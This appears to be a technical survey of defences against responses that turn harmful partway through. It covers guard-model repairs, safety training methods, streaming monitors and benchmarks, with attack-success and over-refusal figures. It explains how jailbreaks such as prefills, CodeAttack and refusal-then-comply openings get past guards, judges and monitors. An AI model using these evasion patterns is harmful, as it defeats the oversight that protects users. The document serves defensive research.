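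For most guards, the method used 300 training examples in which a refusal had changed a correct verdict, and 150 ordinary ones to preserve normal behaviour. It disabled between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components. On WildGuardTest, the average detection failure rate when the refusal came at the start fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. WildGuard improved most, from 37.7% to 2.9%, while GuardReasoner 1B still failed 11.7% of the time. The repair also worked for refusals in other positions and on other datasets.

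The side effects look small in the summary scores. The average F1 score for detecting harm, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 75.3 to 75.0. The guards recognised 96.9% of genuine refusals, down from 98.9%.

But on average, the repaired guards flagged more of the unaltered harmful responses (76.7%, up from 71.6%), so a flat F1 score means that they also raised more false alarms. The published figures imply that the average number of false alarms rose from about 52 to about 81 among 1,406 harmless responses. For Llama Guard 3 1B, it roughly doubled, from 79 to 168. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the guards being more likely to call any response harmful. Comparing the repaired guards with the originals at the same false alarm rate would show how much.

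The researchers also tested the repair with the same three refusals they had used to build it, so it might work less well on new wording.

### What better training data would contain

Aegis2 is a partial example of better training data. It adds 5,200 synthetic safe responses that go beyond direct refusals, for example by explaining the harm, offering other help or steering the conversation somewhere safer. Many of these responses contain no standard refusal, so a guard trained on them can rely less on refusal wording to tell safe responses from harmful ones.

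The more obvious gap is the lack of harmful responses that contain refusals. Fine-tuned models like those of Kazdan and colleagues, which refuse and then comply, could supply some of them. The set should also include harmful responses that open with disclaimers or long harmless answers, and the harmful content should start at many different points.

Adding only harmful examples could teach the guard the opposite shortcut, that a refusal followed by more text is always harmful. Each opening should therefore appear with both a harmful and a harmless continuation, so that the guard must use the continuation to predict the label.

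### How to score a two-phase output

An evaluation should let the model finish its response and give the judge all of it. JailbreakBench stops responses at 150 tokens by default, and *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) stops them at 100. The 2026 paper tells its judge to count incomplete responses that are heading towards harm, but that wouldn't catch a response with no sign of harm until token 301.

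An opening refusal shouldn't count as a success for the defence. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, treats a response as harmful if it meaningfully helps someone cause harm, even if it includes a disclaimer or partial refusal. The automated judging in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) begins with refusal detection, which works for two-phase outputs only if the later checks still run after the system detects a refusal.

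A judge should count an attack as successful only if the response contains harmful content that answers the original request. The absence of a refusal isn't enough. Ideally, the judge also rates how useful the content is. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) used four levels of severity for responses from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to capture those that seem to refuse but still leak harmful information. The ordinary attack success rate was 22.6%, and the severity-weighted rate was 52.7%. The weighted rate gives partial credit for partial leaks, so it doesn't mean that 52.7% of the attacks fully succeeded.

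Evaluators should also label where the harmful content begins in each harmful response, preferably by sentence. They could then report the attack success rate separately for early and late starts, and check whether the judge misses more harm after longer openings.

Finally, people need to check the judge's verdicts on two-phase outputs specifically, because overall accuracy can hide a serious weakness. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a combination of three automated judges agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 examples but missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology. If two-phase outputs made up 5% of a test set, a judge could get all of them wrong and still be 95% accurate.

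## Training models to refuse or recover partway through a response

Models seldom refuse late in a response, largely because few of their training examples show this. Several research groups have tried the obvious remedy, which is to train on responses that turn harmful and then recover. Others have changed what the training rewards or how the model represents refusal internally.

Most of these methods greatly reduce attack success rates in their developers' tests. But only two, decoupled refusal training and adversarial safety alignment, were tested on responses with a harmless first phase. Whether the others help against such responses can only be inferred from other results.

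### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They gave the model the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, then trained it to continue with the refusal. Half the time k was 0, which amounts to ordinary safety training. Otherwise k was a random number from 1 to 100.

To keep the model useful, they mixed in ordinary requests x′, paired with the answers y′ that the original model had given. The training minimises

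0.2 × [−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + 0.8 × [−log P(y′ | x′)]

The first part shrinks as the model becomes more likely to refuse after a harmful start, and the second shrinks the closer the model stays to its old answers on ordinary requests.

The table shows the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, so these are historical results.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
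| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training seemed to make the model's answers only slightly worse. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Later work found much worse side effects. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) used recovery-example training as a baseline on five models. On Llama 3 8B, the training cut the average ASR over six attacks from 10.9% to 2.2%, but the model's compliance with harmless requests that look harmful fell from 98% to 26%, and its score for conversation quality fell from 6.4 to 3.8 out of 10. On Gemma 2 9B, the training barely improved safety and still lowered average accuracy on general benchmarks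 from 67.5% to 51.4%. The method's value therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the training settings.

Qi and colleagues used openings that were harmful from the first token, both in training and in their prefill tests. In the training examples, the refusal started at token 101 at the latest. A model trained this way might still recover from harm that starts at token 301, but it wasn't trained to. Lyu and colleagues also found that recovery was noticeably worse when a harmful passage came inside a refusal than when it came at the start.

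### A refusal signal at every token

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) extends the idea with decoupled refusal training, which adds a second term to the training objective:

−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ) − Σₜ log P(refusal token | x, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁)

The first term is much the same as in recovery-example training, except that k can be anything up to the full length of the harmful answer. The second trains the model to make a refusal more likely at every token position in the harmful answer. A 200-token harmful answer therefore gives the model one switch to refusal to learn from under the first term and 200 under the second.

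The second term has the most effect at positions where the model is least likely to refuse. A position where the refusal token has a probability of 1% adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the total, compared with about 0.7 when the probability is 50%. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model doesn't learn to write them.

The researchers built the safety data from 3,000 harmful instructions, with refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo and harmful answers from a deliberately corrupted Llama 3 8B. They added 60,000 ordinary examples. People judged whether each attack had succeeded. The table shows the results for Llama 3 70B, which is also an old model now.

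| Attack | Ordinary safety training | First term only | Second term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 86.0% | 88.0% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| PAIR | 76.0% | 78.0% | 36.0% | 24.0% |
| JailbreakChat | 41.0% | 35.5% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| SelfCipher | 51.5% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CompletingAttack | 95.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| AutoDAN | 74.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% | 2.0% |
| Average | 70.6% | 47.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |

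Of the attacks tested, CodeAttack is the most relevant to two-phase outputs. The model completes a piece of code, and the harmful request emerges only after the code reaches a certain length. The first term gave no protection against this attack, while the second term cut its success rate by about two thirds. Direct preference optimization on the same safety data didn't help either. Including harmful answers in the training data therefore wasn't enough, and the token-by-token signal seems to have made the difference.

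The researchers also supplied an opening that refused the request and then offered to answer it anyway. The model stayed safe on every query they tried.

These two tests make decoupled refusal training one of the better-supported methods for late harm. However, the supplied refusal was short, and the CodeAttack results don't show how much harmless text came before the harm. Refusals did move later. With ordinary safety training, only 20% of the refusal tokens in safe responses came after the start, compared with 50% to 55% for the new variants. With the second term, 22.3% of responses contained a refusal token after the 30th position, which is late by the standards of ordinary safety training but far short of token 301.

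A model that refuses partway through a response could still give harmful details before it refuses. The researchers checked for this with a stricter test, which counted a response as safe only if it contained no harmful steps. The success rates hardly changed, so the model nearly always refused before giving any.

### Training on the hardest positions

Decoupled refusal training trains a model to refuse at every position in a harmful answer, but it doesn't insert harmful text into safe answers. Lyu and colleagues do insert it in their method, adversarial safety alignment, and they concentrate the training on the positions where the model is most likely to continue the harmful text.

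For each harmful request, they cut a refusal off at 32 random positions and add a 50-token harmful passage at each. They then score the resulting partial responses:

Φ = H − R

H is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the harmful continuation. R is the same average for the most likely of four short refusals. Suppose the model gives each harmful token a probability of 50% at one position and each token of the best refusal 10%. Then Φ = H − R = ln 0.5 − ln 0.1, or about 1.6. If the probabilities at another position are 40% and 30%, Φ is only about 0.3.

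The method searches for the position with the highest Φ and trains the model to return to the refusal from there. That position can change as the model improves, so the method repeats the search at each training step. Half of each training batch consists of ordinary requests, to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

The table compares this method with recovery-example training on harmful passages of 50 tokens.

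| Model | Recovery examples, passage inside a refusal | Adversarial alignment, passage inside a refusal | Recovery examples, passage at the start | Adversarial alignment, passage at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.3% | 3.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 2.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.0% | 2.1% | 13.5% | 18.1% |

Adversarial alignment was much better when the harmful content came inside a refusal, but no better when the content came at the start, and somewhat worse in that case on Gemma 2 9B. It also helped against attacks that work only through the prompt. On Llama-2-7B, the extra training cut GCG's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5%.

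Unlike most work in this area, the main test has a harmless first phase, but that phase is always a refusal. The researchers also inserted the harmful passage themselves, as they did in training. If a response instead began with 300 tokens of useful security advice, the model would have no earlier refusal to return to. It would also have to detect the harm as it began, rather than after 50 tokens.

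The keyword-based judging adds some uncertainty, because a model could write another 40 harmful tokens, then refuse, and still pass. The paper reports no measurements of over-refusal, so it's unclear whether the improved model also refuses more harmless requests.

### Rewarding the whole output

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as it can without breaking the safety rules. OpenAI had previously treated safety as a choice between refusing and complying. Under the new approach, the model may answer a risky question with general information and leave out the practical details.

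The method keeps the two stages of deliberative alignment. In the first, the examples now teach the model to answer fully, answer within limits, or decline and suggest something else. The second is reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = h × s

where h measures how helpful the final response is and s how well it follows the safety rules, both from 0 to 1. A clear or severe violation gives s = 0, which makes the whole reward 0 no matter how helpful the response is. A useful refusal can still earn a good reward, because h also counts indirect help such as safer alternatives.

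OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training, and kept everything else the same. On about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe when it was plainly harmless or malicious. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal acts, although its unsafe answers tended to be less severe.

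Human reviewers then compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's rules. They rated 90% of the safe-completion responses as safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. They rated the safe-completion response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained response more helpful 30% of the time. The share of clearly unsafe responses was a third lower with safe-completion training.

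OpenAI also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, which had refusal training. Among unsafe answers to questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's and 42.7% of o3's had moderate or high potential for harm. The models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the training.

Scoring the whole output matters for two-phase outputs because the request may give little reason to refuse. If a prompt looks harmless, a reward for correctly choosing whether to refuse or comply would favour compliance, even if the response turns harmful at token 301. Safe-completion training lowers the reward for that late harm. A two-phase response with helpfulness h = 0.9 and safety s = 0 gets a reward of 0, whereas one that stops after the harmless part might get 0.6, with h = 0.6 and s = 1.

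This works only if the grader detects the late harm. If a safe opening causes it to give s = 1, the two-phase response receives a reward of 0.9 and training encourages the behaviour it should discourage. The usual limits of reinforcement learning also apply. A single score doesn't show where the harm began, and the model has to produce two-phase outputs during training before the reward can discourage them.

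Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI group their main results by the user's intent and the type of harm, not by where in the response the harm begins. Safe-completion training does give a model practice at discussing a sensitive subject and stopping short of dangerous detail, which is what it would need to do at the point where a two-phase output shifts from harmless to harmful text. It is an open question whether that practice still works when a prompt is designed to cause the shift.

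### Penalising harmful intent as it accumulates

Zhou and colleagues, whose probe stopped detecting harmful intent once a response had begun, use a method they call causal GRPO to try to give the model feedback on individual tokens.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several continuations of the same text and is trained to favour those that score above the group's average. Zhou and colleagues start many of these groups partway through a harmful response, for example after an opening that agrees to a harmful request or after part of a harmful answer. Some continuations keep going with the harmful response and others turn back, so the model can learn from the difference.

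A second probe supplies the penalty. It turns the model's hidden state at each token t into a vector and compares it with the vector for the original harmful request. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones:

penalty at token t = max(0, similarity − τ)

The threshold τ worked best at 0.2. At a similarity of 0.7, each token receives a penalty of 0.5. A continuation that stays harmful for 100 tokens therefore receives a total penalty of 50, while one that stops being harmful after ten tokens receives only 5 if the later tokens fall below the threshold. A general reward for coherent, helpful writing discourages the model from avoiding the penalty by writing nothing.

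On AdvBench, prefill attacks succeeded 11% to 51% of the time on the four models tested with ordinary safety training, and 0% of the time on all four with causal GRPO. CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as encrypted code, still succeeded about a quarter of the time on every model. Many of the comparison figures come from other papers, so differences in set-up could explain some of the gaps between methods.

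Zhou and colleagues want the internal signal of harmful intent to persist whatever the model writes, including a refusal, but their penalty works only if the similarity falls when the model refuses. The training views they list for harmful requests include agreement and harmful answers but no refusals, so the probe may well behave as the penalty requires. But it would then measure something closer to compliance with a harmful request than to intent alone.

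The tests used standard jailbreaks and responses that began by agreeing to the harmful request, so they don't show what happens after a long harmless answer. The training also starts from openly harmful requests, whereas a Sugar-Coated Poison prompt openly states a harmless task. In principle, a penalty that builds up token by token suits harm that appears late in a response, but the model would first have to recognise the shift from harmless to harmful text.

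### Several refusal mechanisms instead of one

Coalson and Hong take a different approach, borrowing the idea of a fail-closed system from safety engineering. Such a system defaults to a safe state when part of it breaks, like a door that locks when the power goes out. They argue that current models fail open, because suppressing a single refusal direction is often enough to make them comply.

Their training finds the direction that most strongly controls refusal, removes it from the model's hidden states, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then looks for the next direction and removes both. After ten rounds, the model should have several ways to refuse that don't depend on one another. At each round, the removal is

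h′ = h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span all the refusal directions found so far. If the hidden state is (2, 1, 3) and the training has already found the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), h′ is (0, 0, 3). Only the third number is left, so any refusal has to come from there.

The data consist of 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 4,700 harmless prompts with helpful answers, all written by the model itself. A second term in the objective penalises any change from the original model's predictions on the harmless prompts.

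Coalson and Hong's method had an average attack success rate of 1.6% across five models and six attacks. Recovery-example training averaged 11.1%, mostly because it hardly worked on Gemma 2 9B. The closest competitor, which trains models to resist disturbances to their hidden states, averaged 2.1%, and its difference from Coalson and Hong's method was not quite statistically significant. FlipAttack still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B.

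The internal tests support the main idea. In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions at once raised the ASR only from 0% to 1%. In a version trained with only the latest direction removed at each round, the ASR rose to 97%. None of the jailbreaks completely suppressed all the active directions. However, the last five directions were almost inactive on every prompt, so the model probably has fewer than ten working mechanisms of this kind.

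The main tests used jailbreak prompts, and Coalson and Hong also tried prefills. They didn't measure whether the extra directions stay active through a long harmless passage. Redundancy should help if such a passage weakens one refusal signal and leaves others intact, but it may make little difference if the passage weakens them all or the model doesn't recognise the turn as harmful.

### Making the early decision explicit

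The methods so far are meant to make safety last longer into a response. ShallowDefend, from Ma and colleagues, is instead designed to make better use of the first part, on the premise that it largely determines the rest. Before each reply, the model writes a short assessment of what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, then states whether it will comply or refuse.

Because the decision is a readable label, a simple rule can check it. Ma and colleagues trained models on conversations where the researchers already knew whether the user's goal was harmful. The reward was 1 if the model's final decision correctly classified that goal and the model also wrote a reply, and 0 otherwise. In another version, an automated judge scored the reply itself, and the model could also choose to redirect the user.

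The training data was an equal mix of harmless conversations and harmful ones, which came from five kinds of multi-turn attack. The table gives the average share of safe responses across five sets of multi-turn attacks, and the share for one of those sets, which people wrote.

| Model | Average, original model | Average, rule-based reward | Average, judge's reward | Human-written attacks, original model | Human-written attacks, rule-based reward | Human-written attacks, judge's reward |
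|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 90.4% | 92.9% | 38.0% | 58.5% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1% | 93.4% | 87.6% | 22.3% | 75.2% | 63.1% |

The decision matters more for safety than the assessment does. When Ma and colleagues left out the decision, safety fell on every test, and on the human-written attacks the model was less safe than the original Llama model. Leaving out the assessment reduced safety less but made the model refuse more harmless requests.

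These conversations often begin harmlessly, but the harmless part is in earlier messages. The model makes a new decision before each reply, so the tests don't cover harm that starts partway through a reply. Ma and colleagues also replayed fixed attacks, which couldn't adapt to the defence.

When a reply is meant to start harmless and turn harmful, the model can refuse before writing anything if its assessment detects the instruction that leads to the turn. If the model misses that instruction, the training adds little protection later in the reply, because the trained model's predictions after the decision gradually become almost the same as they were before training. ShallowDefend could therefore complement training on late recovery but probably can't replace it.

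### What the training costs

The most obvious drawback is over-refusal, which several of these studies measured with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The starting point in the table is the original model, except for decoupled refusal training, where it is a model with ordinary safety training.

| Method | Model | Harmless prompts refused at the start | Refused with the method |
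|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples, as tested by Coalson and Hong | average of five | 7.6% | 41.2% |
| Fail-closed alignment | average of the same five | 7.6% | 20.4% |
| Decoupled refusal training | Llama 3 70B | 18.8% | 64.0% |
| Decoupled refusal training with borderline examples | Llama 3 70B | 18.8% | 18.0% |
| ShallowDefend, rule-based reward | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 20.4% |
| ShallowDefend, rule-based reward | Qwen3-8B | 7.2% | 26.4% |

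The studies used different parts of XSTest and different ways of counting refusals, so only comparisons within a study are reliable. Coalson and Hong, for example, tested each model on only 50 of the prompts.

Adding 200 borderline examples almost entirely removed the extra refusals caused by decoupled refusal training, while the average attack success rate rose only from 8.8% to 13.2%. But those examples came from XSTest itself, as did 200 of the training prompts for fail-closed alignment, so both methods might do worse on less familiar kinds of harmless requests. On a second benchmark, XSB, ShallowDefend with the rule-based reward raised the refusal rate from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen.

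General ability usually suffered less. Decoupled refusal training lowered the average helpfulness score of Llama 3 70B from 81.9 to 81.4, and that of the version Meta had already trained to follow instructions from 89.3 to 87.0. After causal GRPO, scores on mathematics, programming and truthfulness changed by between −1.6 and +3.7 points. Those tests contain little that a cautious model would refuse, so they barely measure over-refusal.

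A model trained to refuse at any point may also break off a legitimate answer. For example, a long guide to computer security might have to explain how an attack works before it explains the defence. A model that stopped while explaining the attack would leave the user with an incomplete answer. If an automated system depended on that answer, several minutes of its work could be lost.

XSTest is poorly suited to detecting wrongful refusals partway through a response, because its prompts are short questions and a model usually has little reason to stop once it starts to answer one. The chance of a wrongful refusal also grows with the length of the response. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly refusing at each token, about 10% of its 1,000-token answers would contain a refusal.

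Developers could measure how often a model wrongly stops partway through a response by testing it on long, legitimate answers that come close to harmful content. The same answers would be useful training data when paired with responses that start the same way but turn harmful. Without the legitimate answers, the model might learn to refuse whenever the subject changes after a long harmless passage.

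Safe-completion training lets a model respond to rising risk by leaving out dangerous details and continuing with the rest, which is less disruptive than a refusal. In OpenAI's controlled comparison, this training made answers more helpful without making them less safe, but the comparison didn't measure how well the model adjusts partway through an answer.

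## Checking a response while it is being written

Even a model trained to recover may fail to stop when its response turns harmful, so developers can also check the text as the model writes it. Unlike a filter on the prompt, this check can run again after the harmful text begins. Running it more often lets less harmful text through but creates more chances to stop a harmless answer by mistake.

Some systems have the model judge its own partial response. Others use a streaming monitor, which can be a separate model or a small classifier that reads the main model's hidden states.

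### Any-Depth Alignment

Chat models read a conversation with a few formatting tokens that mark where the assistant's turn begins. Refusals in safety training usually come straight after these role tokens, which is part of the reason alignment is often shallow. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, make use of the same association later in the response. Their method has four steps:

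1. The system pauses at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the response so far.
2. It adds the role tokens to the end of the copy, as if a new assistant turn were starting.
3. It then checks for harm in one of two ways. In the lookahead version, the model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens, and the system looks for a refusal. In the probe version, a linear probe reads the hidden states at the added role tokens.
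4. If the check finds harm, the system ends the response. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the model carries on with the original text.

The lookahead version needs no training. The researchers used about 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations for the probe. Probes on the role tokens were over 99.5% accurate on held-out examples from every model family tested, and they were consistently better than probes on the last token the model had written.

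In Llama 3.1 8B, as the text got longer, harmful and harmless responses became easier to tell apart at the role tokens but harder at the last written token. This may help explain why Zhou and colleagues' probe stopped detecting harmful intent once a response had begun, since the information can still be present in the model but hard to read at ordinary tokens. The two results aren't fully comparable, though, because a longer harmful response also gives the model more harmful text to recognise.

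### Refusal after 500 harmful tokens

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests at length. Its responses averaged over 3,500 tokens, and they used the first part of each as a prefill for other models. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model, after 500 harmful tokens. The last column covers the harmless prompts in XSTest.

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused or flagged |
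|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (no added defence) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| Deep alignment (recovery examples) | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its response is harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% | 20.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B, a separate guard model | 99.6% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 98.7% | 8.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, lookahead | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% | 6.2% |
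| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.4% |

With deep alignment, the model refused about half the time, which is better than one might expect from training examples in which the refusal starts by token 101. The probe did best on every set, but asking the model a simple question about its own response came close. The probe's main advantage was raising far fewer false alarms.

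The 0.4% appears to count only the probe's alarms. A user would also encounter the refusals Gemma makes without any added defence, so the probe doesn't reduce over-refusal from 14.0% to 0.4%.

The lookahead version also worked on Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model. With a 100-token harmful prefill, the model alone refused less than 25% of AdvBench requests. With the lookahead, it refused more than 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. Fifty steps of ordinary instruction fine-tuning cut deep alignment's refusal rate from 90% to 10% at a depth of 100 tokens, whereas the probe's was still above 99% after 1,000 steps.

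These tests don't cover late onset directly, because the prefills come from the openings of harmful responses. At a depth of 500, the probe is applied to 500 tokens of a harmful answer. If a response turned harmful at token 301 and the system checked every 25 tokens, the check at token 325 would cover 300 harmless tokens and only 25 harmful ones. The probe might still detect the change, then or at token 350, but a near-perfect score on uniformly harmful text doesn't show how soon it would do so.

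### MetaDefense

Jiang and Pan (2025), in *MetaDefense*, train the model itself to label text as harmful or harmless, first for the request and then for the partial response. The number of tokens before the next check depends on the model's confidence:

k = γ × P(harmless)

With γ = 32, a model that assigns a 95% probability to its text being harmless writes about 30 more tokens before checking again. If the probability is 60%, it writes about 19.

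The method is meant for models that an attacker has fine-tuned. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced the average attack success rate over four styles of prompt to 3.5%. Most of the reduction came from the check on the request, which alone gave an average of 4.2%, compared with 23.7% for the checks during generation. Some of that gap may exist because the system doesn't remove the text written before it stops a response, so the judge can still count that text as harmful.

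A two-phase attack could get past the stronger of these checks by making the request look harmless. The checks during generation would then have to detect the shift from harmless to harmful text, and their training isn't ideal for this. Jiang and Pan cut each harmful response at a random point and label everything before the cut "harmful", even if the harmful content only appears after the cut.

### Learning where harm begins from one label

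Streaming monitors face the same problem, because they must score every token and most safety datasets have labels only for whole responses. Suppose a response labeled "unsafe" has 300 harmless tokens followed by 100 harmful ones. Copying that label to every token would train the monitor to classify the harmless opening as unsafe too.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's solution, which gives most of the training weight to the tokens that the monitor already scores as most harmful. Ant Group's SingProbe does much the same. If pₜ is the monitor's score for token t, between 0 and 1, a softmax with temperature T gives the token the weight

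wₜ = e^(pₜ/T) / (e^(p₁/T) + … + e^(pₙ/T))

If the monitor scores the 300 harmless tokens at 0.05 and the 100 harmful ones at 0.9, the plain mean is 0.26. Softmax weights at a low temperature (T = 0.1) give the highest scores nearly all the weight, so the weighted mean is about 0.90.

Neither monitor uses this weighted mean as its final score. During training, the weights determine how much the error at each token counts. When the label is "unsafe", the error at a token with score pₜ is −ln pₜ, which is about 3.0 for a score of 0.05 and 0.1 for 0.9.

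| Weighting | Mean score | Share of weight on the harmless opening | Total training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.26 | 75% | 2.27 |
| Softmax, T = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.06% | 0.11 |

When all parts of the response have equal weight, training can reduce the error most by wrongly raising the monitor's scores in the harmless opening. Softmax weights make the opening contribute very little to the error, so its scores can stay low.

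Anthropic's version applies the softmax to the scores before converting them to probabilities, with a temperature of 1. Each token's weight is then proportional to p / (1 − p), so the harmless opening in the example would get about 1.7% of the weight. The monitor also averages its raw scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one unusual token can't trigger an alarm.

Responses labelled "safe" are essential for learning where harm begins. Any high score in one of them is a false alarm, and the weighting makes those errors count most. If the monitor gives a high score to the harmless opening of an unsafe response, the "unsafe" label does not correct the error, so the correction has to come from safe responses with similar openings. The training data should therefore pair the same kind of opening with both harmful and harmless endings, as with the guard models that learned to treat refusals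 as a sign of safety.

The method also depends on the monitor's own scores, which are unreliable at the start of training. *SingProbe Technical Report* warns that scores that are high by chance could get too much weight early on. SingProbe therefore starts with nearly equal weights and moves towards softmax weights as its scores spread out.

### Labelling tokens by continuing the response

Alibaba used more computation to find the onset before training Qwen3Guard-Stream. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the company cut off each unsafe response after every token and had several language models continue it. If a guard model rated at least 85% of the completed responses unsafe or "controversial", a label for borderline cases, the last token before the cut became a candidate for the onset.

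A second judge then read only the text up to that token and was told not to guess what would follow. The onset is the first token at which both tests indicate harm, and that token and all later ones are labeled unsafe.

The second judge is very important for two-phase outputs. If the prompt contains an instruction to end with harmful content, nearly every continuation of a harmless opening may become harmful, and the first test alone would then place the onset far too early.

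The procedure takes a lot of compute. With ten continuations per token, which may not be the number actually used, a 400-token response would need 4,000 continuations. The SingProbe team gives this as a reason for preferring softmax weights.

StreamGuard, the monitor in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), also learns from continuations, but it is meant to forecast whether a response will become harmful. To save computation on long responses, its developers train it on many positions near the beginning and fewer later. That makes sense for ordinary responses but gives the monitor less training at the positions where late harm begins.

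Li and colleagues took the token labels for their monitor from FineHarm, a dataset they built with labels for individual sentences and words. They had a language model label the sentences, then labelled the content words in harmful sentences as harmful. This takes less computation than generating continuations, but it can mark a word as harmful when the harm comes from the whole sentence.

### A second check before blocking

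Words that look dangerous at first can turn out to be part of a warning or a safety lesson. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second check to Qwen3Guard-Stream. When the first monitor flags a token, a version of the same model with extra training predicts how the response will continue, reasons about the whole text and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The system stops the response only if both results are "unsafe".

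Wang and colleagues tested this with four kinds of jailbreak and four sets of harmless but sensitive prompts. The table gives the averages when the protected model was GPT-4o, which is now old.

| Monitor | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 24.0% | 11.4% |
| FreoStream (0.6B) | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| FreoStream without the second check | 12.0% | 28.7% |
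| FreoStream without the new training for the first monitor | 17.1% | 7.1% |

The second check accounts for almost all of the reduction in over-refusal and lets through very few extra attacks. The lower attack success rate comes from retraining the first monitor.

The reason the retraining works is less clear. It combines an update gˢ, computed from token safety labels, with an update gʳ, computed from reasoning examples. To avoid learning anything irrelevant to safety, it keeps only the part of gʳ that lies along gˢ:

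update = gˢ + λ × c × gˢ, where c = (gʳ · gˢ) / ‖gˢ‖²

If gˢ = (2, 0) and gʳ = (1, 3), then c = 2/4 = 0.5. With λ = 1, the update is (3, 0), which points in the same direction as gˢ and is 1.5 times as long. The reasoning examples can therefore change the size of a training step but not its direction. The improvement may come mostly from training on more jailbreak data. The token labels came from Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, so FreoStream may reproduce some of that monitor's mistakes.

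The second check has two weaknesses when harmful content comes late in a response. It can only cancel alarms raised by the first monitor, so it never runs if that monitor misses the shift to harmful content. It also runs while the protected model keeps writing, and its reasoning can be up to 1,024 tokens long. Unless the system holds text back, a user could see a lot of harmful content before the second check finishes.

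### Testing monitors on responses that begin safely

A common way to score a streaming monitor is to count a harmful response as caught if the monitor raises an alarm at any point. Fang and colleagues compare monitors using this rule, which gives full credit for an alarm at token 5 even if the harm begins at token 301.

The Ant Group team built SingStreamBench to test whether monitors stay quiet until harm begins. Its examples fall into six tiers:

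| Tier | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | original | original |
| 1 | harmful | safe refusal |
| 2 | original | safe opening with a safe continuation |
| 3 | original | background or a disclaimer, then the harmful response |
| 4 | original, with added background | original harmful response |
| 5 | one harmful question and one to three safe ones | safe answers, then the harmful one |

Tiers 3 and 5 contain two-phase outputs. Tiers 1 and 2 test for false alarms, since a monitor that reacts to a harmful request or a particular kind of opening will flag safe responses in those tiers.

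To build the benchmark, the team took requests and responses from existing safety datasets and kept those whose labels three language models all judged correct. The models then wrote the added openings, background and refusals. One of them, Kimi-K2.6, went sentence by sentence to locate each point where harmful content began. The full set has 2,428 examples, and people checked a core set of 210.

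The table shows the token-level AUC (also called AUROC), which measures how reliably the monitor scores unsafe tokens above safe ones. The last four monitors all read the hidden states of the same model, Ling-3.0-flash, but the team trained them differently.

| Monitor | Core set | Full set | FineHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, strict setting | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.954 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict setting | 0.868 | 0.845 | 0.955 |
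| Equal weights | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.947 |
| Anthropic's training method, reproduced | 0.953 | 0.934 | 0.956 |
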